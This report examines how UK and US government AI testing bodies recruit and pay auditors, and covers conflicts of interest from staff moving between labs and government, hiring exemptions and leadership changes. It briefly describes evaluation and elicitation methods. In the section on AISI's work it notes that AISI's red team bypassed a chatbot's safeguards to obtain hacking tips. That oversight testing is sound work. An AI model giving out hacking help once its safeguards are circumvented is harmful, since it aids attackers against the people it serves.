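# Staffing government AI auditors: expertise, pay and moves between public bodies and AI labs

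## Why governments struggle to hire AI auditors, and how conflicts arise

A few governments now test the most capable AI systems themselves, often before the developers release them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The United States has a testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The center was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The European Union has an AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. A government AI auditor is a public employee or appointee who tests or assesses these systems for a government, whether or not the body they work for has legal powers over the developers. These developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others,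 are called frontier labs.

AI labs employ many of the people who could do an auditor's job well, and pay them far more than a civil servant earns. A government can try to train its own experts or get them from the labs. If it gets them from the labs, the person judging a company's model may have worked for that company, own a stake in it, or hope to work there next.

### What an auditor does before a release

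Testing usually starts from a worry, such as that a model could break into a company's network with little human help. The auditor turns the worry into tasks with checkable outcomes, such as reaching a file on a practice network. Someone then has to build software that gives the model its tasks, lets it run commands, records what it does and scores the result. The software has to run each task many times, because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. According to the advert for the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* post, the team responsible for this work maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluations, and systems for running evaluations at scale.

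A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it bad instructions and no tools. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, so that poor handling is no longer a plausible explanation for failure. Doing this badly is dangerous because it can make a model look safer than it is. According to an AISI advert reposted by the job site Jobijoba, staff running cybersecurity tests give the model tools for working inside an operating system and call on it repeatedly. In tests that don't require the model to act in an environment, they may fine-tune it (train it a little further) or rework the prompts.

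The rest of the auditor's job is to judge whether a score means anything outside the test and how it compares with earlier models and with what a person could do unaided, then explain this to ministers who will not read the logs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this access to ministers to attract recruits. Its *Expression of Interest* notice for technical staff advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

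Governments can find many of the necessary skills in universities and security firms, which have plenty of statisticians, biologists, programmers and people who know how to attack a network. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, and the labs' own recruitment shows how much they value this experience. In its advert for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, OpenAI asks for familiarity with distillation (training one model on another's outputs), supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and policy optimization (adjusting a model by rewarding good results), but lists background knowledge of cybersecurity only as "nice to have".

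Applicants for OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role need strong intuition for frontier-model research but no earlier experience in safety. The recruit will train frontier models, turn real failures of AI agents into measurements, and work alongside the teams that do the main training. Outsiders can read the published methods, but practice with unreleased models and records of failures in use is mostly available at the labs. An institute with pre-release access can offer some of it.

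A government hiring AI auditors is bidding against the whole AI industry, since the same skills are needed to build products. Some of the industry's jobs also closely resemble the government's own. For example, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* will create evaluations, build autonomous agents to study the dangers, and turn the findings into demonstrations for policymakers.

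### How large the pay gap is

Lab adverts give salary ranges, so the gap between lab and government pay is easy to estimate, though the ranges don't show where most recruits fall within them. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, sets out the US federal pay limits. Most federal specialists are paid on the General Schedule, but a small number hold senior scientific and professional posts with a higher ceiling.

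For Britain, the Grade 6 pay range comes from the advert for *Head of Data Services* (2026) at DSIT, the department that houses AISI. Grade 6 is the highest grade below the senior civil service, whose pay scale comes from *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026). For the labs, the table adds OpenAI's lower-paid *Researcher, Alignment Science* post and a London post at Anthropic, taken from the job site Built In's copy of the advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their makers intend.

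| Post | Annual salary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, frontier red team, San Francisco | $320,000–$850,000 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks, San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, alignment science | $250,000–$445,000, plus equity | OpenAI |
| US General Schedule, ceiling | $197,200 | Kupor |
| US senior scientific and professional posts, highest ceiling | $228,000 | Kupor |
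| Anthropic, alignment science, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Built In |
| UK Grade 6 | £69,675–£82,860 | DSIT |
| UK senior civil service, Band 1 | £86,000–£117,800 | *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* |

Even with bonuses, most US federal employees may receive no more than $253,100 in a year, which is about where OpenAI's lowest pay range begins. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, by the advocacy group ARI, cites interviews by the research organisation RAND in which one private recruiter said their company pays software engineers more than any senior federal executive may legally earn.

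Pay is easier to compare within London, where both salaries are in the same currency. A researcher there could start at the bottom of Anthropic's range, on £260,000, or at the top of Grade 6, on £82,860. Anthropic would pay £177,140 more a year, or 3.1 times as much. The civil service pension narrows the gap. AISI quotes an employer contribution of 28.97% of base salary, or about £24,000 on £82,860. This brings the government's offer to roughly £107,000 and the ratio down to 2.4, not counting any pension contribution from Anthropic.

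Promotion doesn't close the pay gap either. DSIT advertised for a director general to run AI and emerging technology at up to £174,000 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*), which is £86,000 less than the lab's starting figure for a researcher. AISI's special allowances raise its specialists' pay to as much as £145,000, also well below the lab's figure.

The pay gap is also widening. In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising alignment research jobs in London at £250,000–£270,000. By June the top of the range had risen to £370,000. That year senior British civil servants received a general pay rise of 2.5%, and American federal staff received 1%.

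Equity, rather than salary, may be the biggest part of a lab's offer. OpenAI's adverts mention equity without giving a figure, but Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and press accounts of the filing give some idea of scale. Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that mostly depend on four years' service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The company had 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which works out at about $4.5 million a head. A typical engineer may hold far less, since early and senior people tend to have the most and some units belong to people who aren't employees,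 but even a small fraction of that average would be worth far more than a civil service pension.

Motives other than money can draw people to government. AISI offers researchers early access to models from several labs, whereas lab employees mostly see their own company's. It also offers freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, says many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology or a "startup" atmosphere. A public body can therefore pay less than the labs if enough people will accept it, but it is unclear whether those people have the scarce skills and how long they will stay.

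### The choices open to a public body

Slow hiring also makes it harder to recruit AI auditors, though probably less so than pay. The America First Policy Institute criticizes the ordinary federal process for its rigid ranking rules and inflexible recruitment. But OPM has let agencies bypass most of that process for technical AI jobs through 2028, and the institute concedes that attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting among them.

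A public body short of auditors can train its own staff, but this takes years, and auditing methods may change within months. Better training also makes staff more attractive to AI labs.

A government can pay specialists more, but this requires approval and creates large pay gaps between colleagues of similar rank. British departments generally need approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a cabinet-level finance minister, for pay above £174,000. They have more freedom to offer a Pivotal Role Allowance, but only to keep senior staff who show signs of leaving, not to attract recruits. American agencies can add bonuses, but the limit on total pay caps these at $55,900 for a specialist at the top of the General Schedule, unless the Office of Personnel Management grants an exception for a critical post.

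A government can borrow people through secondments, in which a person works temporarily for one organisation while keeping a job with, and often pay from, another. The drawbacks are a short stay and divided loyalty. One long-standing American scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, brings in staff from universities, nonprofits and publicly funded research centers and lets the two sides share the expense, but it was not designed for companies, where most of the AI expertise is. A person can also serve as a special government employee for up to 130 days a year without leaving a private-sector job.

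Governments that hire auditors directly from AI labs get scarce expertise immediately, but they also take on any conflicts of interest from a recruit's shares, friendships and career plans.

The last option is to contract the work out, which avoids the government pay scale. But a testing firm may want the labs as customers too, and the government still needs someone on staff who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

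### How a career move can bias an official

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees. A move from industry to government is called entry, and a move from government to industry is called exit. The concern is regulatory capture, in which the public body comes to serve that industry rather than the public. Capture affects a whole institution and can happen without any exchange of staff, for instance if the body relies on companies for everything it knows. A conflict of interest is one person's situation, and many people who have one still behave properly.

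The most visible conflict of interest is stock ownership. An auditor who still owns shares in a former employer could lose money if a bad test result delays a release. One remedy is recusal, which means staying out of a matter in which one has a personal or financial interest. Recusal works well in an agency that oversees thousands of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. An auditor recused from one of them gives up a large part of the job, including comparing that lab's models with its rivals'.

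The other remedy is divestiture, which means selling or giving up a financial holding to remove the conflict. The auditor can then do all the work, but may lose a lot of money. In April 2026 Anthropic let some current and former employees sell shares at $25.91 each. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives an assumed listing price of $74. At that price, someone who sold $1 million of stock in April to take a government job would have given up about $1.9 million in further gains, plus any unvested shares. The actual listing price may differ, and staff who stayed would face limits on selling, but the potential loss helps explain why the America First Policy Institute counts divestment among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join government.

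Auditors recruited from an AI lab can remain loyal to it even after selling their shares. Someone who spent five years at a lab has friends there and learned there which risks to take seriously, so they may honestly find the lab's reasons for releasing a model sensible. Someone who left after a quarrel may instead be biased against the lab. Recusing recruits from audits of their former employer helps, but it can't correct for an outlook they share with the industry as a whole.

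Auditors who leave for a lab take confidential knowledge with them. They may have seen unreleased models from competing labs, and they know how the government tests. Their new employer could learn what its rivals are about to release or, perhaps worse for the public, which tasks its next model will face. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving government during which the rules bar certain jobs or contacts. A year's wait might make knowledge of a rival's model outdated, but it would help less with knowledge of test methods, which an agency may keep using.

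Section 207(c) of the US federal criminal code bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for one year after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job at a lab. For officials outside certain named ranks, the pay threshold for 2026 is $197,220, as Kupor explains. The General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, stops at $197,200. An auditor at the top of that scale therefore earns $20 a year too little to be covered, although other limits on former officials apply at any salary.

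The hope of a future job can affect officials' conduct long before they leave, and there are two opposing theories of how. According to the quid pro quo hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that may later hire them. This predicts lax regulation, especially of likely employers, and probably more of it as departure approaches. According to the schooling hypothesis, officials regulate strictly because doing so builds or displays the expertise that firms later pay for. This predicts that officials who hope to move to industry will be stricter than those who don't.

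Telling the two hypotheses apart requires evidence of how strict auditors were before they left for the labs. Counting departures isn't enough, because both hypotheses assume that officials care about outside jobs. Economists have looked for this kind of evidence mainly among financial regulators.

An auditor who hopes to work for an AI lab could be strict when testing a model but lenient when reporting the results. Getting a model to reveal a dangerous ability that the lab's own staff missed demonstrates the skill that labs pay for. But outsiders can hardly check the auditor's judgement about how alarming to make the finding sound, and softer wording might please a future employer.

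The disagreement matters for anyone setting a cooling-off period. If officials go easy on companies in the hope of a job, a longer wait weakens the temptation, but if they are strict in order to impress future employers, it removes a reason for strictness. Either way, a long wait will deter some of the people the government is trying to recruit.

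## Britain's AI Security Institute: extra pay and faster hiring

AISI's best-paid technical specialists earn £145,000 a year, while an ordinary civil servant of similar grade earns at most £82,860. AISI also hires some of these specialists without the open competition that British law normally requires. With these exemptions, it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it has published little about how long its recruits stay.

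### A base salary plus an allowance

AISI places each technical post at one of five levels, numbered 3 to 7. Recruits get a civil service base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, AISI pays the allowance with the rest of the salary, and staff can spend it as they like. In 2025 the top package in the advert for the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* post was £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary and £76,230, more than half, was the allowance.

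The British government has a separate pay framework, called Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT), for its digital specialists. AISI puts its research posts outside that framework too, because it says they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary, which is about £19,900 a year on a base of £68,770. On the full £145,000, it would contribute about £42,000. The government therefore saves about £22,000 a year on each specialist at the top level, who receives that much less in pension contributions. This loss may not matter much to someone planning to spend two years in government, but it makes a long career at AISI less attractive than the headline salary suggests.

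By August 2026 AISI had raised the base salaries and cut the allowances by the same amounts:

| Level | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 | Total, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
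| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

This change did not raise take-home pay for a specialist at level 7. The higher base salary added about £1,700 to the yearly pension contribution, or 1% of the whole package. Lab salaries were rising much faster that year.

The 2026 base of £74,605 falls inside the ordinary Grade 6 range, so the allowance is a reasonable measure of how much the exemption adds to pay. Including the pension contribution, a level 7 specialist receives about £166,600 a year, compared with roughly £107,000 for the best-paid Grade 6 official. Anthropic's London starting salary of £260,000 is still 1.6 times the AISI specialist's total.

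The exemption has produced some odd pay gaps inside AISI. In spring 2026 the institute advertised for a deputy director to run its recruitment, finance and security, on a salary of £81,000 to £117,800 (*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, published under the old name, AI Safety Institute). Every engineer at level 6 or above earns more than the top of that range. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for the head of the whole organisation.

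AISI's leaders don't seem to think £145,000 is enough. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* notice advertised a job working on "non-standard reward approaches" and described pay and retention as top priorities. The job's salary was £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical package.

Rank is probably a harder obstacle to raising the pay ceiling than the budget. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, AISI receives £66 million a year. Raising 100 technical staff to £260,000 each would cost an extra £11.5 million to £19.5 million a year, depending on where their current salaries fall between £145,000 and £65,000. That is 17% to 30% of the budget, which would be painful but possible. But each of those researchers would earn far more than the director general above them, whose job, as Dunton reported, covers 500 staff and AI regulation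 as well as AISI.

### Hiring without an open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, exempt appointments if the needs of the civil service justify it. In the year to March 2025, the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 4,498 such appointments "by exception" out of 60,544, or about 7%. Departments make most of these on their own authority, usually for no more than two years.

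That freedom does not extend to highly paid recruits. Under the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a department needs the commission's prior approval to appoint anyone by exception at Pay Band 2, typically a director, or anyone of any rank whose salary reaches the bottom of that band. AISI's allowances presumably push some ordinary engineers over this line, since the commission's records list software engineers at "Pay Band 2", a label that can refer to salary rather than rank. The pay exemption therefore made the hiring exemption harder to use, because AISI would have had to make a separate case to the commission for each well-paid recruit.

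AISI took its hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two bodies agreed to try "class approvals", which give a department permission for a set of appointments before it knows whom it will appoint.

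To get the approval, DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. The commission allowed a small number of appointments and set conditions on the type of role and on selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI then reported on the people it had hired. After seeing how the arrangement worked, the commission let DSIT make more of these appointments and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Every six months, it publishes the names and job titles of appointees at Pay Band 2 and above.

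Technical applicants to AISI must still send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and sit two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas, but it has less freedom to do so for policy staff. Security vetting can still rule out or delay people from abroad. For example, the Strategic Awareness post required a clearance for which applicants must have lived in Britain for at least two years. AISI hasn't published its average hiring time, so it is unclear how close it gets to a week.

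The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people, 15 of whom went to AISI. It covers April to September 2025, with a few later entries. The AISI recruits include the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, and the chief information security officer. All 15 were appointed temporarily for 24 months. The other 18 were all on secondment, 12 of them as lawyers at the competition regulator.

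AISI's full number of exceptions is higher, because the list leaves out staff below Pay Band 2 and people whose names the government kept confidential. Asked about its appointments since July 2024, DSIT said in its *Response* that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI, but it didn't say how many. The commission's account of the class approvals gives no total either.

The two-year terms may become a problem. AISI appointed all 15 people under the Civil Service Commission's exception for temporary posts, not its separate exception for highly specialist skills. The commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) explains that the temporary exception depends on the work being urgent or short-term. That description fit a new institute in 2024, but testing frontier models is now a permanent task. The review, which covered lower-paid appointments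 across government, also criticized some departments for taking the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner.

The first of the 15 approvals, which AISI reported in April 2025, should run out around spring 2027. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms* page, a department needs fresh approval to keep someone by exception beyond two years, or to use a second exception for the same person within 12 months. Departments can also make temporary staff permanent. AISI can keep these people if they want to stay, but it will have to justify doing so just as their experience makes them more valuable to a lab.

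### The people AISI has recruited

In June 2026 AISI said it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The deputy director advert from the spring gave a total of around 250. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May republished by The Indian Express, gave roughly 100, but may have counted only technical staff.

Several of AISI's leaders came from AI labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI says its other technical staff bring experience from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but it doesn't publish how many have worked at a frontier lab.

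The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down or left pay packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called their time at AISI a "tour of duty". This suggests that the £145,000 ceiling doesn't put off everyone with better offers, and that some staff never meant to stay long. One recruit, Xander Davies, is an American who chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. At 25 he was leading its red team, the group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A young researcher at AISI gets responsibility that might take years to reach at a large company, and gives up less to join than someone with a decade of equity in an AI lab.

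According to the New York Times, the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Either way, people who have trained such models can supply some of the missing information from memory, though what they remember will go out of date.

AISI's published work suggests that its staff are skilled. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Higher pay probably helped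 AISI recruit these people, but so did its computing resources and early access to models, and nobody has separated the effects.

Having skilled staff did not give AISI access to every model. In September 2026 it did no pre-release testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until American authorities had tested them.

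### Changes at the top, and what is missing on turnover

AISI had three directors in about a year. Oliver Ilott, the first, moved up in 2025 to run AI policy at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, then took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). UKTN described DSIT as a "now scrapped department", but AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent body in November.

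AISI had planned to split its leadership between a director, responsible for policy, national security and operations, and an equally senior scientist. It advertised both jobs in June 2026, the second in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice. The director's advert included an expected, but not contractually required, stay of at least three years. In August AISI named Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes him as a career civil servant who had led AISI's research and evaluation teams as deputy director of its research unit. In November AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and called both men its directors.

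In August 2025 Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between Downing Street and AISI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called "personal circumstances" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She remains AISI's vice-chair, advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

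By late November AISI's careers page also listed Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an academic, as former research director. It didn't show whether they had left the institute altogether or where they had gone. The two people now running AISI came from government and start-ups, so its leadership has less lab experience than it did in June. That matters less if the teams below them are intact, but AISI has not published figures that would show whether they are.

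There are no public figures on AISI's staff turnover, average length of service or where leavers went. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the allowance keeps people or only attracts them. De Zoete has written to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, but ITPro described his letter as being about access to models. In late November the careers page listed no technical vacancies, which could mean that AISI had filled its posts or had stopped hiring. The leadership changes are poor evidence about the rest of the staff, because Ilott and Beaumont both stayed in government and neither had come from a lab.

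### Ian Hogarth's investments

The public record on conflicts of interest is much fuller for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, than for its researchers. Hogarth, a technology investor, invested early in Anthropic. When he took charge of AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023, the government announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or safety tools for them (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

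DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four of his investments that conflicted directly with the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although DSIT considered it outside the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares, but DSIT doesn't explain how the arrangement works.

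Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of sale. Private shares can take months to sell, and fixing the price at the start meant he could not profit from waiting, or from a favourable event that his own organisation had helped bring about.

It also cost him a lot of money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could be worth $900 billion. Later share issues would have diluted an early investor's stake, but the loss was still very large. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

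Hogarth remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, and the 2025 declaration also lists him as chair of one technology company and a director of several others. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest. He also promised not to share confidential AISI information with his outside interests.

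That promise is harder to check than a sale of shares. AISI's chair may learn how capable the next models are months before the market does, and this could help an investor judge companies that use AI but don't develop it. Recusing himself from decisions about AI developers wouldn't cover such a case. Hogarth also declared other holdings that DSIT judged irrelevant to AISI's work. The declaration doesn't name them, so the public has to trust the judgement of the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official. The government did promise regular checks as the taskforce's scope developed.

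### Rules for researchers who come from labs

AISI has published nothing comparable for its researchers. All of them, including those hired by exception, are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to be impartial and honest. The department is responsible for checking their backgrounds and dealing with any conflicts of interest. The Civil Service Commission recommended in its 2024 review that every request for an exception include a thorough look at such conflicts. It also found that some departments make recruits declare any real or apparent conflict to their director and agree on a remedy.

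AISI may well do the same, but its adverts and careers page describe checks for criminal records, security risks and past fraud without mentioning shares in AI companies. Outsiders can't tell whether a recruit from OpenAI must sell their shares, or whether they may test OpenAI's models. A strict rule would be expensive for the recruit, as it was for Hogarth, and AISI has no equity to offer in return. But the researchers who run the tests and interpret the results have more direct influence over the findings than the chair does.

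## The US testing center: a small budget and ordinary federal pay

The American testing center has no special allowance like AISI's, but its best-paid specialists earn about as much. The center can pay up to $197,200 a year, and AISI's top package of £145,000 is worth about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound. The two bodies differ far more in size and stability. The American center has a small fraction of AISI's budget and has had no permanent director since July 2026. By the end of September 2026, none of its teams was hiring.

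The center is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Developers submit their models for testing voluntarily.

### Pay and hiring speed

In February 2026 the center sought a specialist to test American and foreign models, build software for the tests and brief officials on the results. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200.

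NIST has its own pay system, which replaces the General Schedule's 15 grades with five broad bands and ties pay rises to performance. The post covered Bands IV and V. In its pay charts for Washington and San Francisco, where the center has offices, NIST (2026) sets these ranges for staff who don't supervise others:

| Band | Matching General Schedule grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
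| IV | 13–14 | $121,785–$187,093 | $133,060–$197,200 |
| V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

Broad bands give managers more say over a recruit's starting salary, but they have the same pay ceiling as the General Schedule. They also have the same addition to basic pay in San Francisco, which OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) lists as 46.34%. A specialist there who starts at the bottom of Band V can gain only $12,250 before reaching the ceiling. NIST pays every Band V supervisor in San Francisco $197,200, so becoming a manager may bring no raise.

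Researchers on Anthropic's frontier red team, in the same city, start at $320,000, or 1.6 times the federal ceiling. That ceiling is rising slowly. NIST (2025) offered up to $195,200 for a CAISI post advertised in December 2025, and the maximum was only $2,000 higher two months later.

Hiring rules are less of an obstacle. NIST recruited for the February post under direct-hire authority, which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so it could skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. The personnel office sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, although some displaced federal employees still get priority. NIST used the same authority to recruit for the center's Agent Security team.

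The application still has some of the old bureaucratic requirements. NIST asks applicants to show experience of "customer service" as well as machine learning or software engineering, and reads only the first two pages of a résumé. It doesn't count education towards the minimum requirements, so someone who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning must present their research as work experience within those two pages.

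### Whom the conditions exclude

All of the center's employees must be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. This requirement probably excludes more people with scarce skills than any other condition, because the American AI industry relies heavily on researchers from abroad. A permanent resident who has spent years training models at OpenAI can't take the job. AISI recruited an American, Xander Davies, to lead its red team, but the US center couldn't hire a British citizen for similar work.

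Employees must also work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Staff at the San Francisco labs could join the center without moving, but people elsewhere would have to relocate for a temporary job. The center is more flexible with some people who aren't employees, such as the guest researchers mentioned in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

NIST can extend the February appointment to as much as four years without another competition. That is twice the 24 months AISI gave the recruits it hired by exception, and long enough to test several generations of models. The job suits someone who wants a spell in government between other jobs, but people who want a secure public career, one of the few advantages a government usually has over a start-up, will look elsewhere.

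Even the four years aren't secure, because NIST may require a one-year trial period. When it ends, NIST must dismiss the recruit unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Good work may not be enough, because NIST can also consider the agency's needs and the government's goals. A lab employee would therefore give up unvested equity for a job that could end after a year because priorities had changed.

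Recruits must also pass a drug test and may face random testing later. This could deter people in San Francisco who use marijuana, which California law permits.

Recruits must file Form OGE-450, a confidential report of their financial interests, within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. This is a clearer requirement than anything AISI has published for its researchers. But the form only helps ethics officials find conflicts, not resolve them, and the public can't see it. Because it is filed after recruits start, someone coming from a lab could resign before learning which shares they must sell or which models they can't test, unless the center raises the matter earlier.

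### A budget for a few dozen people

The center received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's budget is about eight times as large according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and almost six times as large according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's own figure of £66 million is nearly nine times the center's budget at $1.35 to the pound.

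The center doesn't appear to publish a headcount. The best indication is Transformer's July 2026 estimate that AISI had more than three times as many staff. If AISI had about 200 people, as it said in June, the American center had fewer than 67.

The budget suggests an even smaller staff. The midpoint of the salary range in the February advert is about $159,500, so 60 people on that salary would cost $9.6 million. That would leave almost nothing in the budget for benefits, travel or the computing power needed to test large models. Unless other parts of NIST lend staff or cover some of the costs, the center probably employs a few dozen people across six teams.

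The House science committee has unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the center in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, which would give it slightly more than AISI. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

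A bigger budget would let the center hire more people, but federal pay rules would still limit what it could pay them. Raising 40 specialists from $197,200 to Anthropic's starting salary of $320,000 would cost about $4.9 million a year. That is half of the center's present budget but only a quarter of the $20 million H.R. 9363 would provide, so under the bill the center could afford to match the bottom of the labs' range for a staff of that size.

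Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for more money when he testified to the committee in July 2026. He said it was hard to recruit anyone to government, and harder to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, his solution was an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty". These may appeal to people who would accept a federal salary for two or three years but not for a whole career.

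Tours of duty also have drawbacks. If 40 specialists each stay for two years, the center has to replace 20 of them every year to stay the same size. It must train the newcomers and check their finances, and it loses its most experienced testers just as they become most useful. Many of those leaving would presumably go to a lab, so testers would face the temptation to please a future employer from the start.

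### Directors, departures and the White House

The center's staff had reason to feel insecure well before 2026. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of probationary federal employees, mostly recent hires, including dozens at NIST. It is unclear how many of those worked at the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, but it was so new that most of its staff must have been recent hires.

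The institute's purpose changed the same year, when the Commerce Department announced that it would become CAISI. Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and said the new center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. Much of the testing continued, but people who had joined a safety institute now worked for a center whose stated aims included helping the industry.

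In April 2026 the center lost a new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment, reportedly because the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from a career in government research, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

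Fall resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk called this the center's second leadership change in three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported a Commerce official's claim that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. If so, his departure was less surprising, but the department had filled the job only temporarily just as the work was becoming more important. CyberScoop noted that the White House had recently made the center one of its main ways of judging which models represent a leap in cyber and other capabilities.

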